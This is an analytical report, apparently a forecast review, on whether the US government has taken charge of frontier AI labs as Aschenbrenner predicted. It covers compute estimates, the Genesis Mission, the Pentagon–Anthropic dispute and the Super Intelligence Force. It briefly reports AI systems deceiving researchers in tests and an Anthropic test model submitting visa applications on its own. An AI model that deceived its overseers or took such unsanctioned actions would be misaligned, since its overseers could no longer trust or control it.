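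Writing for the research group Epoch AI in July 2025, Berg and Ho also calculated how large a training run an AI project of historic size could carry out. They assumed that the government would spend $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware, and that a dollar would buy 30% more computing each year. If the project then used all its chips for a single training run of 100 days, at 40% of their theoretical speed, it would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. As a check, they extrapolated Nvidia's sales and assumed that the project took over most of the AI chips in the country, the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's H100s. This gave 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

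Their main estimate lies between the two, at 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and ten times what Aschenbrenner had expected from a 2028 data center. The training run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought planned gas plants could supply it if the government used the Defense Production Act to prioritize the project's orders. They warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that researchers need time for smaller trial runs before attempting one this large.

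The biggest technology companies were expected to spend nearly three times this estimate's budget on clusters in 2026. A government that pooled their chips could still manage a run of this size. If it had to buy its own, it could no longer realistically complete the run by the end of 2027, because the estimate is based on three years of spending and Congress has not begun to fund it.

By the same formula, and at the prices Berg and Ho used, the government could have trained a model with about 6 × 10²⁶ operations if it had spent the full $5 billion on one cluster. That is 50% more than their estimate for Grok 3, the largest model they knew of in mid-2025. The sum is very small for a Manhattan Project, but it would have been enough for a serious attempt at one government-owned frontier model. The administration chose to divide it among many agencies and hundreds of projects.

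### Genesis as a base for a later project

Genesis could still be an early stage of something larger, as the uranium committee was for the bomb. The order requires a platform that can support "large-scale model training". The department already had secure sites and staff with clearances, and it now has working relationships with the leading AI labs. It is also getting bigger computers. NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century* describes two that the company is building with the department at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, one with 10,000 of its AI chips and another, Solstice, with 100,000 of a newer kind. Gil has been vocal about the government's shortage of AI supercomputers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

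These computers, though large for a science program, are small for The Project. Even if each chip in Solstice matched ten H100s, the machine would have less than 4% of the computing power in Berg and Ho's pooled national project. Genesis also relies on the labs for much of its AI. Its partners supply existing models and federal scientists apply them, whereas in The Project, officials would decide what the labs build next.

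The mission is also more open than a weapons project could be. The energy secretary's annual report to the president must cover publications, and in August 2026 the Department of Energy launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative, listed on its page *The Genesis Mission* (2025). Around the time of the launch, Gil and the physicist Kathryn Moler wrote in *Science* that the data, methods and code of AI-assisted research should be open to public scrutiny.

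Officials could classify the work quickly in an emergency, but they would still need the companies' clusters, because most of the chips are there. Genesis would save them some time on contracts, clearances and buildings. It would be a clearer sign of a change in purpose if the department decided to train a general-purpose model to rival those of the leading labs and keep it secret.

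## Whether the government has taken charge of the leading labs

Private companies own nearly all the large clusters, so the forecast now depends mainly on who decides what those clusters train. In December 2026 the companies still made that decision, the leading labs had not merged, and none had moved its core researchers to a secure government site. But the Pentagon had spent much of the year fighting one lab over how the military could use its AI, and the president had put the director of national intelligence in charge of an AI task force.

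### Three premises and their critics

Aschenbrenner's argument that the government will take over has three premises:

1. Superintelligence will be a decisive military technology.
2. Private companies can neither protect it from foreign spies nor be trusted to command it.
3. Purchasing, licensing and regulation will not solve these problems, so officials will take charge through a single project.

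In support of the first premise, Aschenbrenner forecasts in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence will probably make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. Critics answer that electricity and computing also transformed warfare, yet the government never took over the power companies or the computer industry. It bought what it needed and kept only the final steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. If AI is a general input like electricity or computing, the Pentagon can buy the same models as everyone else and guard its own data and tools.

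Defenders of the forecast reply that AGI calls for more secrecy than electricity did and could concentrate power more. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, has the finished product, while someone who steals a power plant's blueprints still has to build the plant. Electricity spread over decades through many firms, but an intelligence explosion could put one company far ahead of every rival within months.

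This reply has become stronger since 2024, because AI agents now need much less extra software to do useful work. An agent that can repair a company's code can also search an enemy's code for vulnerabilities. But a thief also needs many chips to run a stolen model at scale, and officials can restrict chips without intervening in the labs.

The evidence on espionage is fairly strong. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) concludes that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report for the claim that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Aschenbrenner expects government help to come with extreme vetting, constant monitoring, less freedom to quit, and work inside a SCIF, a facility for handling classified information.

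Dubach objects that secrecy would protect less than Aschenbrenner thinks. Governments could control the atomic bomb because they could control uranium and plutonium, but rivals can work out AI methods from published papers and finished products, as the Chinese lab DeepSeek did in January 2025 with a model comparable to OpenAI's o1. In any case, intelligence agencies can vet a company's staff and guard its buildings while the company runs its own research, so espionage is a good reason for heavy federal involvement in security but a weaker one for federal command of the labs.

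Aschenbrenner compares putting a company's chief executive in charge of superintelligence to putting one in charge of the nuclear arsenal. He adds that the labs' own safeguards failed their first test in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days after about 700 employees threatened to resign.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Gibbons accepts that both technologies give single individuals enormous responsibility. But a president who launches a missile kills people directly, while a released AI model causes harm later, when malicious users exploit it at scale. A chain of command like the one for launching weapons would do little to prevent that harm, because the important decision is whether to release the model.

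American nuclear command also rests with one person, the president, and Gibbons cites polling in which most Americans were uncomfortable with that arrangement. Aschenbrenner would reply that a president works within courts, laws and a military whose generals can refuse illegal orders. Those checks are a real advantage over a company board, but they do not make a government project safe. Dubach points out that a state team racing China would be under the same pressure to cut corners, and would be working with AI systems that have already deceived researchers in tests.

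The third premise is the weakest. Aschenbrenner argues that regulation is slow and that competing labs will not slow down for safety unless someone coordinates them. But a regulator with the power to order a pause could coordinate them without running any lab. He might answer that no regulator could act fast enough, or have enough secret information, during an intelligence explosion. Even if he is right, officials have to agree with him before the explosion starts.

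### The position at the end of 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. These were small compared with the kind of partnership Aschenbrenner had in mind. His example was the B-29 bomber, which Boeing made with the military during the Second World War and which cost more than the Manhattan Project. The four AI agreements together were worth at most $800 million, about 0.2% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent on capital projects that year. The Pentagon was paying for military uses of models that the companies would have trained anyway.

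The agreements also kept the labs in competition, since the Pentagon hired four rivals at once. Dubach notes that Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model the government authorized for classified networks. That put the model in secure facilities, but its developers still worked in company offices. The government could be hiding a project, as it hid the Manhattan Project from Vice President Truman, but it would have trouble hiding the disappearance of several hundred well-known researchers.

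The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, had even less control over the labs, because its tests were voluntary and a lab could release a model without consulting it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept.

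If Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its AI, the Pentagon could cancel its contract, label it a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act. Under the Act, officials would use the software even without the company's agreement, according to sources cited in Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). A senior defense official told Axios that the aim was to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without safeguards (*Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026).

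The threats were inconsistent, since one treated Claude as too risky to use and another as too important to do without. The Act was also an uncertain basis for the demand. During Covid, officials used it to increase production of vaccines and ventilators, which is different from making a company change its product. A defense consultant told Axios that Anthropic could argue in court that the Pentagon wanted custom software, while the Act speeds up production of goods already on the market.

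Hastings-Woodhouse describes a much more ambitious use of the same law, which also lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to national defense. A president who directed enough AI chips to a government project could prevent anyone else from training a frontier model. The result would resemble nationalization, although the state would not own any labs. Experts disagree about whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts, but it is probably the most direct legal route to The Project.

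Hegseth did not try anything like it. Anthropic refused his terms on February 26, and on March 3 he designated the company a supply chain risk instead of using the Act. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes this as the first such designation of an American company. The department then gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had other suppliers because OpenAI and xAI had accepted its demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*.

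Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different conclusions. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Lin noted that the Pentagon had continued to seek work with Anthropic after labeling it a risk. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude and barring it from defense work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

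Even if Hegseth had used the Act and won, he would have gained only unrestricted use of one company's model, not control over what Anthropic trained next, who else could buy it, or what its competitors did. The penalty he chose is also hard to reconcile with The Project. An official who believed that a lab was about to build a decisive weapon would want to take control of it. Hegseth instead expelled Anthropic from the military's systems and left it free to train more powerful models for other customers.

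The dispute supports Aschenbrenner's view of how officials think. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from performing national security work. This reasoning is close to the argument that a chief executive should not control a military capability. But so far, officials have applied it only to how the military uses AI and have left AI development to the companies.

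### Mythos and the June order

One candidate for the terrifying demonstration Aschenbrenner predicted came in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute mentions the result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026).

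In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In an order on AI and cybersecurity signed on June 2, Trump asked the labs for early access to advanced models. He also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to work with industry to find and fix software flaws, CGTN (2026) reported.

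The labs' participation is voluntary. The final executive order requests about a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump had canceled a signing ceremony in May because he did not want to hinder the American lead over China, Newsday reported. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was still asking the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

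Still, a spokesman for the same group had told NOTUS that the order was "an immense shift" in tone for an administration that had rejected AI safety as a concern. Alarm about hacking did lead the government to act, as Aschenbrenner expected, but it chose voluntary testing. He could argue that a blackout would worry every senator, not just the specialists who worry about a break-in on a test network. That is plausible, but his predicted date would then depend on a real disaster, or something close to one, happening before the end of 2028.

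### The Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Aschenbrenner had suggested that labs might agree to merge much as they made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. The accord resembles those commitments, but the signatories promised to police themselves and remain competitors.

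Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other members include the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries.

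The task force's main job is to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). It has 120 days from October 15, when it adopted its charter, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. Michael is also building a system through which labs would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other incidents.

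After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the force's leaders warned the labs that they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate fixes. But the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, and Trump has announced no power for the force to license a model, halt a training run or direct a lab's research. Ferguson's commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, but it already had that power. With intelligence and defense officials at its center, the force is closer to The Project in its leadership than the Genesis Mission is, but it is less similar in its work because it does not build anything.

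The February report could change who controls the leading labs if it recommends that the government take direct responsibility for the most advanced models, but not if it only recommends extending voluntary reporting.

### Three bills and a reluctant president

Members of Congress have proposed to regulate the labs instead. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

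Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. It would also let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

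That last power comes closest to Aschenbrenner's idea of command, because officials could use it to delay a lab's next training run, though they could not order a run or choose its purpose. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, which would be around July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. An effective regulator would also weaken the case for The Project, since Aschenbrenner assumes in his third premise that regulation will fail.

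Calls for outright nationalization have had little effect on these proposals, all of which would leave the labs in private hands.

On November 19 Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). His opposition makes the stricter bills unlikely to become law soon. It is weaker evidence against The Project, because a president who thinks rules slow the country down might still support a crash program to speed it up. But Trump has not proposed such a program for AGI, and his objection to the first draft of the June order suggests he sees the companies' freedom as part of why the US leads.

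### Dubach's audit, six months later

Dubach compared the essay's forecasts with events up to May 21, 2026, and found that most technical forecasts had held up but most political ones had not. The technical forecasts that held up included the predictions that models would improve by using more computing time before they answer and that electricity would constrain data centers more than chips would. Dubach called the verdict provisional because some deadlines run to 2028 or later. Events since May 2026 have made parts of it out of date.

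| Subject | Dubach's finding in May 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merger of the labs | None | Still none |
| Trillions from Congress | None | Still none |
| Defense Production Act | No use for a national AGI project | Still none |
| Chip exports | Looser controls | Tighter control of Chinese access through overseas data centers |
| Pentagon contracts | Growing, with Anthropic's as an example | Court approval for removing Claude from military systems |
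| White House approach | Commercial and deregulatory | Still mostly so, with a voluntary accord and a task force |

The entry on Pentagon contracts was already out of date in May, because the Pentagon had ordered Claude's removal in March. None of the changes affects Dubach's main finding, that the government has not absorbed the labs.

Dubach suggests several ways the political forecasts could still come true. For example, the Genesis Mission could become a real consolidation of the labs, or a different administration could tighten export controls. But the next president takes office in January 2029, three weeks after Aschenbrenner's deadline, even on the most generous reading. Unless Trump leaves office early, his administration would have to start The Project for that forecast to come true.
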